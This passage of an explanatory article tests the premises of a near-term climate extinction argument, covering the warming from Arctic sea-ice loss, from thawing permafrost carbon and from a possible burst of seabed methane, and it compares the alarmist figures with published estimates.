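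Pistone, Eisenman and Ramanathan (2019), in *Radiative Heating of an Ice-Free Arctic Ocean*, found that losing all the ice would add roughly ten times as much heat in May as in September. An ice-free September would still bring noticeable warming, mainly because that year would also have less ice in June and July.

Cloud weakens the effect further. A cloudy sky reflects much of the sunlight before it reaches the surface, so replacing ice with open water changes the total reflection less. Pistone and colleagues used satellite measurements over open Arctic water to estimate the effect of losing all the sea ice from March to September, with clouds as they are now. The ocean north of 60°N would absorb 21 watts per square metre more than in 1979, averaged over the year. Because the Arctic is a small part of the planet, this amounts to a forcing of 0.71 watts per square metre averaged over the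 whole Earth.

They chose this case as an extreme. In the average climate model, the Arctic wouldn't be ice-free all year round until the world was 8.7°C warmer than in 1979. The ice had actually retreated about twice as much per degree of warming as the models showed, which would lower the figure to roughly 4°C, but ice loss has slowed since then, so that estimate now looks too low.

Hudson (2011), in *Estimating the global radiative impact of the sea ice–albedo feedback*, considered a much more likely summer, with no ice for one month and less than usual in the others. He estimated a forcing of about 0.3 watts per square metre, of which 0.1 had already occurred. A climate sensitivity of 3°C for 3.9 watts per square metre works out at about 0.77°C per watt, which gives the eventual warming in each case:

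| Case, compared with the ice of about 1979 | Forcing (W/m²) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| Ice loss up to 2016 (Pistone and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.16°C |
| One ice-free month, less ice in others (Hudson) | 0.3 | 0.23°C |
| No ice March–September, sky always overcast (Pistone and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.28°C |
| No ice March–September, clouds as now (Pistone and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.55°C |
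| No ice March–September, no clouds at all (Pistone and colleagues) | 2.2 | 1.7°C |
| Wadhams's estimate | 2.6 | 2.0°C |

The conversion slightly overstates the warming, because the sensitivity figure already includes some melting of sea ice. Part of this heating has also already happened. By Hudson's estimates, an ice-free September would add a further 0.2 watts per square metre, or about 0.15°C of warming.

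A model experiment gives a similar result. Wunderling, Willeit and colleagues (2020), in *Global warming due to loss of large ice masses*, took a simplified climate model with 1.5°C of warming and made the Arctic ice as dark as open water every June, July and August. They ran the model for 10,000 years, until its temperature settled. The world ended up 0.19°C warmer and the Arctic more than 1.5°C warmer. The 0.19°C already includes the effects of the resulting extra water vapour and changes in cloud.

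Arctic News uses a much larger number in its sum for 2026. It converts Wadhams's estimate of 2.6 watts per square metre for the loss of reflective ice and snow in the Arctic to 1.6°C of warming. The conversion is reasonable for eventual warming, if anything a little low. The problem is the forcing, which is nearly four times what Pistone and colleagues calculated for the disappearance of all sea ice in every sunlit month. It is even higher than their figure for a cloudless Arctic, a scenario they call perhaps unrealistic. Part of the gap may exist because Arctic News' *Albedo* also counts snow and ice on land. But in that case, reaching 2.6 watts would require most of the Arctic's snow to vanish in spring too, which an ice-free September wouldn't cause.

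Wadhams also suggested in 2016 that these feedbacks could add 50% to the warming from carbon emissions. Kyle Armour, one of the scientists in the Science Feedback review, put the contribution of sea ice at about 10%, including the Antarctic. *The Effect of Atmospheric Transmissivity on Model and Observational Estimates* gives about 14% for the Arctic alone. The true effect may be somewhat larger than older estimates because the remaining ice has become less reflective. University of Michigan's *Sea ice's cooling power is waning faster than its area of extent* (2024) reports that changes in Antarctic sea ice since 2016 strengthen the worldwide feedback by 40%. Raising Hudson's 0.3 watts by the same 40% would give about 0.4 watts.

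Even with Wadhams's number, the warming would come too slowly for the extinction argument. The ocean takes up so much heat that only about half of the eventual warming would appear in the first decade. For Hudson's ice-free September, that means less than 0.1°C in ten years, compared with about 0.3°C per decade from the present trend. Climate models also simulate sea ice and its reflectivity, as Alexis Berg noted in the same review, so a forecast of about 3°C by 2100 already includes the effect. If the ice disappeared earlier than in the models, some of that warming would arrive sooner.

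Sea ice also absorbs heat as it melts, and once the ice is gone that heat can warm the water instead, but the amount is small. Perhaps 5,000 cubic kilometres of ice survive the summer now, and melting all of it would take about as much heat as the planet gains in a month from its current energy imbalance. The ocean would still freeze over each winter, and that new ice would absorb heat again the next summer.

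### Why the ice would return, and what its loss would still do

When Steffen Tietsche and colleagues removed all the Arctic sea ice at the start of summer in a climate model, it returned within about two years to the amount expected for the climate of the time. *Arctic unlikely to experience sudden loss of sea ice during 21st century* (2011) describes the study, which tested whether the ice-albedo feedback is strong enough to run by itself, with one ice-free summer making the next more likely until the ice is gone for good. The open water absorbed a lot of extra heat, but it released that heat to the air in autumn and winter because there was no ice to hold it in. Some of the heat then escaped to space, and the warmer Arctic drew less heat from the south.

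A milder version of the same experiment has happened in the real Arctic. After sea ice reached a record low in 2012, the next year's minimum extent was more than a million square kilometres larger.

The amount of summer ice therefore follows the temperature fairly closely, with no threshold beyond which it must vanish. *Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World* notes that in detailed climate models the ice comes back if the world cools. Some simpler models have such a threshold, but whether it appears depends on how they represent the seasons and differences between places.

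The behavior of winter ice is less certain, and the ice may disappear quickly once the ocean becomes too warm to freeze. That would need far more warming than anyone expects by 2030. Heuzé and Jahn cite simulations in which the ice returns every winter until carbon dioxide exceeds 1,900 parts per million, more than four times its present level. Even if ice loss is reversible, the ice would recover only after the world cooled, which people alive today may not see.

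Losing summer ice would greatly change the Arctic itself. Most of the extra warming comes in the cold months, when open water is 10 to 30°C warmer than an ice surface, according to *Arctic amplification is caused by sea-ice loss under increasing CO2*. Polar bears would lose hunting grounds, and the tiny animals at the base of the food web would suffer too. Storm waves would reach coasts that ice now shelters, where some villages are already losing land to the sea. Weather farther south might become more extreme, though researchers disagree about how strong the link is. Some of the heat would also spread over northern Siberia, Alaska and Canada, where much of the ground is permafrost.

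## How much carbon thawing permafrost can release, and how fast

Permafrost is ground that has stayed frozen for at least two years. It underlies about 14 million square kilometres of the northern hemisphere, an area larger than Canada, and holds carbon in the remains of plants that grew there over thousands of years. The second premise of the extinction argument is that this ground will thaw and quickly release its carbon. Permafrost is thawing, and the carbon it releases will add to global warming for centuries. But most estimates of the extra warming by 2100 fall between 0.1 and 0.4°C, and only about 0.01°C is likely by 2030.

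### The carbon in the ground

Cold and waterlogged soils slow the microbes that decompose dead plants, so carbon builds up. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that soils in the northern permafrost region hold 1,460 to 1,600 gigatonnes of carbon. About a fifth of this is in patches of ground without permafrost.

Each part per million of carbon dioxide in the air contains about 2.13 gigatonnes of carbon, so the present 427 parts per million is about 910 gigatonnes. The northern soils therefore hold about 1.7 times as much carbon as the atmosphere. News reports often give a higher multiple. Mogensen (2026), in *Earth’s permafrost could soon release hidden ‘deep carbon,’ supercharging warming*, gives around double, and KSL's *Heat-trapping gas once frozen in Arctic ground is slowly leaking*, an Associated Press story, gives three times. Double is about right for the atmosphere of 1850,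 which Brovkin, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) use for comparison in *Permafrost and Freshwater Systems in the Arctic as Tipping Elements*, but three times is too high for either date.

Releasing all 1,500 gigatonnes of carbon in permafrost would cause far less warming than the 18.44°C given on Arctic News. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon emitted as carbon dioxide warms the world by 1.65°C, so the full amount would add about 2.5°C. That would be a disaster on top of the warming already expected, and any carbon released as methane would make it worse for as long as the methane stayed in the air. But nobody has proposed a way for all of this carbon to escape within a century, let alone a few years.

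### From frozen soil to the air

A few hot summers can't thaw all the frozen carbon, because melting the ice in the ground takes a lot of heat. Thawing a layer one metre thick that is half ice takes about 150 million joules per square metre. An extra watt per square metre flowing into the ground day and night would take nearly five years to supply that much heat. Most of the carbon is in the top three metres, which heat can reach much more easily than the bottom of the permafrost, more than a kilometre down in central Siberia.

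Once the soil thaws, microbes begin to decompose the plant remains. Some decay within years, but much of the material takes decades or centuries. In well-drained soil, the microbes have oxygen and give off carbon dioxide. In waterlogged soil, the oxygen runs out and other microbes produce methane.

Methane accounts for a small share of the carbon that thawing permafrost releases but a larger share of the warming. Schädel, Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action*, assume that 2.3% of the carbon from gradual thaw escapes as methane. Over 100 years, a tonne of carbon released as methane causes about ten times as much warming as a tonne released as carbon dioxide, so the methane adds roughly a quarter to the total warming effect.

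The amount of methane that thawing ground releases therefore depends heavily on where the meltwater goes. Xinhua's *Study finds Arctic landscape changes key to future methane emissions* (2026) describes research at Stordalen Mire, a peatland in northern Sweden, where warming the soil by 5°C for seven years barely changed the microbes. The landscape had changed much more. The area of fens, the fully thawed wetlands that favour methane, had doubled, though this took 50 years. Elsewhere, thawing ground drains and dries out. Brovkin and colleagues report that open water in the Arctic is growing in some places and shrinking in others, with an overall tendency to shrink.

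Plants take back some of the released carbon, because longer summers, extra carbon dioxide and nutrients from decaying soil help them grow. But a new shrub contains much less carbon than several metres of old peat, which took thousands of years to build up.

### Gradual thaw and collapsing ground

Most models that include permafrost carbon simulate only gradual thaw, in which the layer that thaws each summer becomes a little deeper. Abrupt thaw happens where the ground contains so much ice that it collapses when the ice melts. Hillsides slump, and hollows fill with water to form lakes or wetlands. This can expose carbon several metres down within a few years. According to Brovkin and colleagues, ground prone to such collapse covers 20% of the permafrost region but holds about half of its carbon.

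Abrupt thaw is fast but affects small areas. Brovkin and colleagues cite a satellite survey that found more than 4,000 new slumps since 1984 in 70,000 square kilometres of the Arctic. Together they covered 64 square kilometres, or less than 0.1% of the area. In The Weather Network's *Wildfires, permafrost thaw in Canada causing even more climate change* (2026), the permafrost researcher David Olefeldt says that these collapses usually occur at the edges of lakes and wetlands but can release much more carbon than gradual thaw.

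Merritt Turetsky and colleagues made the first Arctic-wide estimate of the carbon released by abrupt thaw in *Carbon release through abrupt permafrost thaw* (2020). Under high emissions, abrupt thaw releases about 40% as much carbon by 2300 as gradual thaw, but it affects the climate about as much because more of the carbon escapes as methane. Less than 5% of the region is likely to be thawing abruptly at any one time (University of Colorado Boulder, 2020). Eroding hillsides make up 3% of the abruptly thawing land by 2300 but account for a third of its carbon losses. Turetsky and colleagues also allowed for emissions changing after the ground collapses, as lakes drain and plants grow back.

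Fire is the other process that most models leave out or underestimate. In northern forests and tundra, 80 to 90% of the carbon that burns comes from below the surface, but global models usually simulate burning only in the vegetation and litter above it. Fire also removes the insulating moss and peat, so the ground beneath thaws faster for years. Schädel and colleagues cite a study of Canadian peatlands in which collapse bogs spread almost three times as fast after fires, and another from northern Alaska in which burned land had nine times as much ground collapse as unburned land.

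Schädel and colleagues added abrupt thaw and fire to a simplified climate model. Gradual thaw alone released the equivalent of 108 to 235 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2100, depending on the emissions scenario. With abrupt thaw and fire included, the range rose to 387 to 624 gigatonnes, and each contributed about a third of the new total.

These larger figures are much less certain than the ones for gradual thaw, and Schädel and colleagues call them first-order estimates. They assume that abrupt thaw speeds up in step with gradual thaw, and they may count some carbon twice because their model can't fully separate soil that thaws gradually from soil that collapses. Their methane estimate comes from Turetsky and colleagues and is at least twice as high as an earlier one cited by the IPCC. Still, leaving these processes out would be worse, because it would mean assuming they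 release nothing.

### How much warming that makes

The IPCC's 2021 estimate is that permafrost will release 18 gigatonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of global warming, with a range of 3.1 to 41. Methane adds the equivalent of another 2.8 gigatonnes. If the world warms by 2.9°C, as Hausfather expects under current policies, the central estimate is:

$$2.9 \times (18 + 2.8) \approx 60 \text{ gigatonnes of carbon}$$

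$$60 \times \frac{1.65}{1000} \approx 0.10\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Counting all 2.9 degrees is slightly generous, because some of that warming, and presumably some of the release, has already happened.

For a high value, take the most pessimistic of the three scenarios in Schädel and colleagues, 624 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and add the stated uncertainty of 278. The result is 902 gigatonnes. Dividing by 3.67, the weight of carbon dioxide relative to the carbon in it, gives 246 gigatonnes of carbon:

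$$246 \times \frac{1.65}{1000} \approx 0.41\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

| Release by 2100 | Carbon equivalent (Gt) | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, central estimate | 60 | 0.10°C |
| IPCC, top of the ranges | 140 | 0.23°C |
| Schädel and colleagues, highest scenario | 170 | 0.28°C |
| The same, plus the stated uncertainty | 246 | 0.41°C |
| All the carbon in the region's soils | 1,500 | 2.5°C |

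The conversion is approximate because methane's warming effect fades much faster than carbon dioxide's. The climate's response to carbon is also uncertain. At the top of the IPCC's likely range, 2.3°C of warming per 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon, the high case would add 0.57°C.

Other researchers get similar results by different methods. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* cites a 2015 estimate of 0.13 to 0.27°C of extra warming by 2100, and KSL reports two studies that give about 0.25°C. Gizmodo describes a September 2026 paper that puts the combined effect of permafrost, wetlands and wildfires at 0.2 to 0.4°C. Andrew Weaver, who made one of the estimates of about 0.25°C, told the Associated Press that this warming doesn't justify scenarios of doom but that people will have to deal with it.

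The yearly emissions are large. Spread over the rest of the century, the IPCC's central estimate is about 3 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equal to 8% of the roughly 38 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide released from fossil fuels each year. Schädel and colleagues project 7 to 15 gigatonnes a year by 2100, which is more than the United States emits now, and no government could stop these emissions.

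Very little of this can happen by 2030. Schädel and colleagues project average emissions of just over 4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year from 2025 to 2050, including those from abrupt thaw and fire. Four years at that rate would warm the world by about 0.008°C. Counting methane by its stronger short-term warming effect would raise the figure, but it would still be well below 0.1°C. To add even 1°C by the end of 2030, permafrost would have to release about 600 gigatonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide. That would be more than 100 times the projected rate and about 15 times the rate at which people now emit carbon from fossil fuels.

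The highest estimate of methane from thawing permafrost in the IPCC's comparison, from Turetsky and colleagues, is 5,300 million tonnes over this century under very high emissions. That is about as much methane as the atmosphere contains today, but spread evenly over 100 years it comes to 53 million tonnes a year, about a sixth of what human activity emits. The extra methane in the air would level off at 12 times the yearly release, or about 640 million tonnes. This is 12% of what the air holds now and would cause less than 0.1°C of warming. The release would be faster than average late in the century, so the effect then could be somewhat larger.

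### Is the region already a net source?

McPherson's claim about methane from permafrost on land is true of some places. The IPCC cites an estimate that growing Arctic lakes emit 1.6 to 5 million tonnes more methane a year than they did 50 years ago. Even the upper figure is less than 2% of human methane emissions. Air measurements detected no trend in methane from the permafrost region as a whole over 30 years, but monitoring stations are few and the IPCC has low confidence that there was no trend.

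Scientists disagree more about carbon dioxide. A few years ago, according to KSL, the Arctic began releasing more heat-trapping gas than it absorbs. Brovkin and colleagues describe the permafrost region's carbon dioxide budget as close to neutral. *Northern high latitudes could become a net carbon source below 2 °C* (Varney, Hooke and colleagues, 2026) cites a range from a net source of 0.66 gigatonnes of carbon a year to a net sink of 1.37 gigatonnes. The largest source in that range equals about 6% of fossil-fuel emissions.

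Estimates differ partly because researchers measure the balance in different ways. Some scale up readings from instruments on the ground, others work backwards from concentrations in the air, and others use models of plants and soil. Ground stations are scarce, especially in winter, when soils lose carbon and plants take up almost none. Only some studies include emissions from fires.

Fires can determine whether northern land absorbs or releases carbon overall. In *After millennia of being a CO₂ sink*, Anna Virkkala's team combined field measurements from across the north and found that 34% of the Arctic and boreal zone is now a source of carbon dioxide. Virkkala told SciTechDaily that many northern ecosystems still absorb carbon, but that source regions and fires cancel out much of this uptake.

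Experiments also suggest both gains and losses of carbon. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Discover 2°C Warming Boosts Arctic Carbon Sink but Weakens Alpine One* (2025) reports that a further 2°C of warming would increase carbon uptake in the Arctic. *Permafrost Thaw Accelerates Old Soil Carbon Release* (2025) reports that deep soils in a 13-year tundra experiment lost old carbon faster than new plants replaced it. These results may both be right, because plants respond quickly to warmth while deep soil responds slowly. In the simulations by Varney and colleagues, northern carbon uptake rises, then declines as the soils respond. Under intermediate emissions, it peaks in the 2050s.

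Models give different dates for when the region as a whole will start releasing more carbon than it absorbs. The central estimate from Varney and colleagues is 2115 under low emissions but 2265 under intermediate ones. Higher emissions delay the change because the extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, even though more permafrost thaws. The date is therefore a poor measure of how much damage the thaw does. A region that absorbs less carbon than before leaves more of it in the air, even if it still absorbs more than it releases.

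Xi, Ciais and colleagues (2026), in *Net release of CO2 from thawing permafrost soil carbon*, expect carbon losses sooner. They included soil carbon below three metres, which most models leave out, and this reduced the north's projected net uptake between 1900 and 2100 by 47 to 74 gigatonnes of carbon. Under high emissions, northern soils become a net source of up to 32 gigatonnes. Most of the acceleration in carbon loss comes after 2050, as summer thaw reaches deeper layers. By the same conversion as before, 74 gigatonnes of lost uptake means about 0.12°C of warming.

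### The dispute over a tipping point

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "tipping point". The ecologist Ted Schuur told the Associated Press that thawing permafrost is one of climate change's scary tipping points because, once the carbon starts leaking, "it's not going to shut off". Mogensen uses the term for the moment when northern permafrost changes from a carbon sink to a source. The extinction argument depends on a much stronger kind of tipping point, a threshold beyond which permafrost across the whole Arctic collapses within years.

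Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues (2024) argue in *No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts* that permafrost has no single global threshold. A hillside or a patch of peat can pass a point of no return, but places reach it at different times because their ice, soil and climate differ. Across the Arctic, the total loss grows roughly in proportion to the warming. Brovkin and colleagues also expect individual places to tip while change across a continent is gradual, although more of the carbon may be lost after a long delay. In 2021, the IPCC left open whether permafrost has a global threshold.

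Some evidence suggests that permafrost could thaw more suddenly. Microbes give off heat as they decompose soil, and if the ground warmed fast enough, that heat might build up and thaw more ground. A 2022 assessment led by David Armstrong McKay, which Brovkin and colleagues cite, estimated that permafrost might collapse widely at around 4°C of global warming. *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) looks for such shifts in climate models at much lower temperatures. Few models can settle the question for permafrost, since only two of the eleven that the IPCC compared in 2021 included permafrost carbon.

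*Permafrost tipping point triggered by warming-driven loss of old carbon* (2026) argues for a tipping point based on a five-year experiment on the Tibetan Plateau. With less than 2°C of added warmth, the increase in carbon released by plants and soil was 1 to 16 times the increase in uptake. This is worrying for alpine grassland, but a threshold at one site is compatible with Nitzbon and colleagues' argument, and ground on the plateau may not behave like Siberian peat.

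As the last ice age ended, carbon dioxide rose abruptly three times, by 10 to 12 parts per million each time. Brovkin and colleagues consider thawing permafrost a plausible cause, and put each release at about 50 gigatonnes of carbon over roughly a century. Burning fossil fuels now releases that much in five years. Methane trapped in Antarctic ice shows that old carbon stores, including permafrost, contributed little methane as the ice age ended. The IPCC concludes, with medium confidence, that future warming won't cause large methane emissions from these stores.

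A self-sustaining thaw would also need a much stronger feedback than anyone has estimated. Schädel and colleagues estimate that permafrost would release 63 gigatonnes of carbon per degree of warming by 2100, even counting abrupt thaw and fire. That carbon would cause about another 0.1°C, which raises the total warming by about 11% under the feedback formula. The ground would have to release about 600 gigatonnes, or 40% of the whole stock, for each degree of warming to cause another. Brovkin and colleagues cite a study suggesting that permafrost could keep the world warming after human emissions end, but that would take centuries.

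Because there is no single threshold, a sudden worldwide release is less likely, but the total release is no smaller. Every tenth of a degree of warming thaws more ground, so, according to the Alfred Wegener Institute, "there is no safety margin of warming". Schädel and colleagues calculate that permafrost and northern fires reduce the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit by 25% if warming is to stay within 1.5°C, and by 17% for 2°C.

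Emissions from thawed ground also continue long after temperatures stop rising. A group of models cited by the IPCC projects that permafrost soils will lose an average of 314 gigatonnes of carbon between 2100 and 2300 under very high emissions, enough to cause another 0.5°C of warming. Under intermediate emissions, the average loss is 17 gigatonnes, enough for about 0.03°C.

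## Could methane under the Arctic seabed escape all at once?

The third premise is that a burst of methane will soon escape from the Arctic seabed. Of the events in the first three premises, only this one could warm the world by more than a degree within a few years. The claim goes back to *Anomalies of methane in the atmosphere over the East Siberian shelf* (2008), in which Shakhova, Semiletov and colleagues considered up to 50 gigatonnes of methane "highly possible for abrupt release at any time". That is nearly ten times as much methane as the air holds now. But the group's highest estimate of actual emissions from the East Siberian seabed is 17 million tonnes a year. At that rate, 50 gigatonnes would take about 3,000 years to escape.

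### A frozen gas under a shallow sea

Methane hydrate is an ice-like solid in which cages of water molecules hold methane. A litre of it contains well over 100 litres of gas, according to Chris Colose in Skeptical Science's *Toward Improved Discussions of Methane & Climate* (2013). Hydrate is stable only when cold and under high pressure. At 0°C it needs about 26 times atmospheric pressure, which occurs roughly 250 metres underwater, so most of it is in sediment beneath the deep ocean.

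The IPCC estimates that hydrates worldwide hold 1,500 to 2,000 gigatonnes of carbon, which is 2,000 to 2,700 gigatonnes of methane. David Archer, who studies ocean sediments at the University of Chicago, calculated in *Methane hydrate stability and anthropogenic climate change* that if a tenth of this methane reached the air within a few years, it would affect the Earth's energy balance as much as a tenfold increase in carbon dioxide. But most hydrate is so deep that he expected any release to take thousands of years.

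The East Siberian Arctic Shelf worried researchers because it may hold hydrate even though most of the sea there is less than 50 metres deep, far too shallow for hydrate to form at the seabed. During the last ice age, the sea was about 120 metres lower and the shelf was dry land, where permafrost formed to great depths. The sea later flooded the shelf, but the frozen ground under the seabed may still be cold enough, and the pressure at depth high enough, to keep hydrate stable.

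The water that covered the shelf was 12 to 15°C warmer than the air had been, according to Mongabay's *Massive methane leak in Arctic could trigger abrupt warming* (2010), and it has been warming the permafrost ever since. Shakhova said that other scientists had assumed the seawater kept the ground frozen. If the permafrost stops trapping the methane, the shallow water does little to keep it from reaching the air. Methane from a deep seabed mostly turns into carbon dioxide on the way up, but on this shelf it doesn't have time to, according to a University of Alaska Fairbanks release on her work.

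### How 50 gigatonnes became a forecast

Shakhova's group had good reason to look for a leak. On a cruise in September 2005, they measured up to 8 parts per million of methane in the air just above the sea, more than four times the normal level. Some of the water held 120 times as much methane as it would in balance with the air. They had no direct evidence of hydrate, but inferred from other measurements that it might be one source.

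The 50 gigatonnes came from a rough calculation. Shakhova and colleagues estimated that the Siberian shelf held at least 540 gigatonnes of methane hydrate, with another 360 gigatonnes of free gas trapped below it. Geological faults covered 1 to 2% of the area, and places where the permafrost had melted right through covered 5 to 10%. They don't show how they got from these figures to 50 gigatonnes, but they probably took 10% of 540, which is 54. The calculation depends on nearly all the hydrate under these weak spots escaping at the same time.

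The size of the store is also doubtful. For climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check*, David Armstrong McKay, who later led the tipping-point assessment that put widespread permafrost collapse at around 4°C, traced the estimate as far as two Russian papers from the 1980s that he couldn't obtain. Nobody had found hydrate in the shallow sediments where the scenario requires it. The IPCC estimates that all the hydrate in and under permafrost holds about 20 gigatonnes of carbon, or 27 gigatonnes of methane. If that is right, the whole store is about half the release predicted in the 2008 abstract.

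Shakhova sounded less certain at other times. In Der Spiegel's *Melting methane in Siberia* (2008), she said that no one could say whether the release would take "years, decades or hundreds of years", although she wouldn't rule out a sudden one. In a 2010 paper, her group wrote that current knowledge "prevents assessing the probability of such a release".

Three years later, in *Vast costs of Arctic change* (2013), a comment in *Nature*, Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams calculated that 50 gigatonnes of methane released over ten years would cost the world an extra 60 trillion dollars. Wadhams is the physicist whose predicted dates for an ice-free summer have a poor record. In a passage quoted by Curry (2013) in *Arctic time bomb*, the three call a release of this size likely, whether the warming seabed releases the gas all at once or gradually over 50 years.

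The gradual version may come partly from a misprint. According to Armstrong McKay, Shakhova's group calculated that emissions growing 5% a year for 50 years would reach 50 million tonnes a year. Their paper gave this as 50 gigatonnes, a thousand times too much, and they later clarified it.

In the scenario that Whiteman and her co-authors modelled, the ten-year release ran from 2015 to 2025. The methane in the air rose by roughly 6% over that decade, but it would have risen several-fold if the scenario had come true.

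Other scientists objected immediately. Dirk Notz, Victor Brovkin and Martin Heimann replied in *Nature*, and the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *No evidence for imminent large methane release* (2013) gives their full letter. They pointed out that the scenario needed emissions from the region to grow almost 1,000-fold, raising worldwide emissions tenfold. They also saw little evidence that the seabed had warmed much. Archer told Roberts (2013), in *How likely is a huge Arctic methane pulse?*, that nobody had proposed a way to release the methane that wouldn't take centuries.

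Wadhams argued in The Ecologist's *Arctic methane catastrophe scenario is based on new empirical observations* that his critics, who weren't Arctic specialists, had overlooked a new mechanism for releasing the methane. As long as some ice remained on the shelf in summer, it kept the water near 0°C, because extra heat went into melting the ice. With the ice gone, satellites had recorded surface water up to 7°C warmer, and waves could mix that warmth down to the seabed, about 50 metres below. He told Roberts that the frozen layer might be only 20 metres thick.

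### How fast the seabed can thaw

The mechanism is real, but even on these figures it is slow. The heat has to pass through sediment that has already thawed before it can melt the ice below, so each further metre takes longer than the last. A standard formula gives the time to thaw to a depth *d*:

$$t \approx \frac{L\,d^2}{2k\,\Delta T}$$

*L* is the heat needed to melt the ice in a cubic metre of ground, about 150 million joules if half of it is ice. *k* is the thermal conductivity of thawed sediment, about 2 watts per metre per degree, and Δ*T* is how far the seabed is above the thawing point. If the seabed stayed 7°C above the thawing point all year, thawing 20 metres would take about 70 years. The real seabed is that warm for a few weeks at most, so the true time is several times longer. Because the depth is squared, thawing 200 metres would take 100 times as long as thawing 20.

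Colose cites a study by Dmitrenko and colleagues, who found warmer water over the coastal part of the shelf but calculated that this warming should have deepened the thaw by only about a metre over the past several decades. Hydrate also absorbs heat as it breaks down, which slows the process further.

The strongest part of Shakhova's case is that it doesn't depend entirely on new thawing. The permafrost has been under water for thousands of years and is already full of holes, so gas can rise through it even where the surrounding ground stays frozen. Her group has also found much stronger bubbling above thawed seabed than above frozen seabed, so more holes would release more methane.

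A sudden release requires gas to build up under pressure as well as holes for it to escape through, and a lid that has leaked for thousands of years is poorly suited to holding that pressure. The group's fast scenario, in which the methane escapes in one to five years, assumes that 3 to 5% of the seabed becomes unstable at the same time. Armstrong McKay found no justification for assuming it would all collapse at once. Smaller bursts do happen. The IPCC mentions hydrate in deep permafrost on land as a possible cause of the craters that have appeared in northern Russia, and underwater landslides can also release gas. Archer considers individual events of this kind too small to matter for the global climate.

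Some of the methane would also never reach the air, because microbes consume part of it in the sediment and more in the water. Vincent Gauci, a methane researcher at the Open University, told Roberts that Whiteman and her co-authors had made an "enormous leap" in assuming that all 50 gigatonnes would get out. But microbial consumption matters less on such a shallow shelf than it would in the deep ocean, and bubbles carry gas to the surface quickly, so it can't be the main argument against a burst.

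### What the seabed releases now

Shakhova's group did fieldwork from 2003 to 2008 and published its first estimate of methane emissions from the whole shelf in *Science* in 2010. Hot Topic's *Siberian seabed methane first numbers* (2010) reports that methane exceeded its normal level in more than 80% of the bottom water and about half of the surface water, and that there were over 100 hotspots. The estimate was 8 million tonnes a year, as much as earlier estimates for all the world's oceans, and the group roughly doubled it in 2013.

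Other measurements have given lower figures. Armstrong McKay cites a reanalysis that found the group had overestimated winter emissions, and a later research cruise with accurate methane detectors. *Constraints on oceanic methane emissions west of Svalbard* estimates seabed emissions on the other side of the Arctic, using air samples from a mountain station on Svalbard and a model of the winds. It puts emissions there in 2014 at no more than 0.2 million tonnes in its more realistic scenario and no more than 1 million in others.

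| Estimate | Area | Methane released (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Shakhova's group, 2010 | East Siberian shelf | 8 |
| Shakhova's group, 2013 | East Siberian shelf | 17 |
| Reanalysis of the group's data | East Siberian shelf | 0–4.5 |
| Later research cruise | East Siberian shelf | 3–4.7 |
| *Constraints on oceanic methane emissions west of Svalbard* | West of Svalbard | at most 0.2 (up to 1 in other scenarios) |
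| IPCC | Hydrates on continental shelves | under 10 |

All sources emit about 560 million tonnes of methane a year, so even the estimate of 17 million tonnes is 3% of the total. Shakhova's group said in 2010 that its estimate didn't alarmingly change the world's methane budget.

The difference between 3 and 17 million tonnes is still large, and the emissions are difficult to measure. Bubbles come up in small patches that vary from day to day, and the total depends on how researchers extrapolate from a few patches to some two million square kilometres. Methane in the water also doesn't always enter the air nearby. *The Transpolar Drift conveys methane from the Siberian Shelf* describes how new sea ice can trap the gas and carry it towards the central Arctic. This may partly explain why estimates that add up individual Arctic sources are higher than those based on methane in the air. Researchers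 are still working on the basic instruments. A 2025 paper, *Calibration of Digital Holographic Camera for Bubble Gas Volumetric Flux Measurements*, is about accurately measuring the volume of gas in the bubbles.

A methane leak may have existed long before anyone found it. In *Methane from the East Siberian Arctic shelf* (2010), Petrenko, Etheridge and other ice-core researchers criticised Shakhova's team for linking the emissions to warming without enough evidence. Armstrong McKay cites the bubbles off Svalbard, which caused alarm until researchers found that the seabed had been leaking for thousands of years. Most of that gas never reaches the air.

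### Earlier warm periods and the recent rise in methane

As the last ice age ended, the sea flooded the Arctic shelf and warmed the ground by 12 to 15°C, far more than the present warming has. If this could set off a sudden release of methane, air bubbles trapped in polar ice at the time should show a rise in the gas.

Methane did rise, from about 0.38 parts per million in the ice age to 0.72 by 1750, an increase of about one gigatonne. It sometimes rose quickly. Petrenko and colleagues found a jump of about 50% some 11,600 years ago, but the isotopes in the gas suggested that the increase came mainly from wetlands. The IPCC concludes from several such studies that hydrates on the shelves released little methane during this period. Between 9,000 and 7,000 years ago, the far north got more summer sunshine than it does now, and the Arctic Ocean had less summer ice. Methane did not spike then,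 or in the even warmer Arctic of 120,000 to 130,000 years ago.

The first of The Ecologist's two objections to this evidence is that the shelf was frozen land early in the present warm period, so the comparison fails. This is partly true, but the sea had covered most of the shelf by about 7,000 years ago. It also covered the shelf during the earlier warm period, when sea level was higher than today.

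The other objection is that air moves through the snow before the bubbles close, which smooths out short spikes. That would hide a small burst but not one of 50 gigatonnes, which would add about 18 parts per million of methane to the air. With a methane lifetime of 12 years, and the signal spread evenly over a century of ice, the burst would still appear as an extra 2 parts per million, about three times the normal level at the time.

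Ice cores go back only about 800,000 years, so they can't rule out larger releases in the more distant past. Hydrates may have contributed to a strong warming about 55 million years ago, though carbon from land is another possible source. Colose notes that the ocean would have had to warm, perhaps for a thousand years, before hydrates could have added to the warming.

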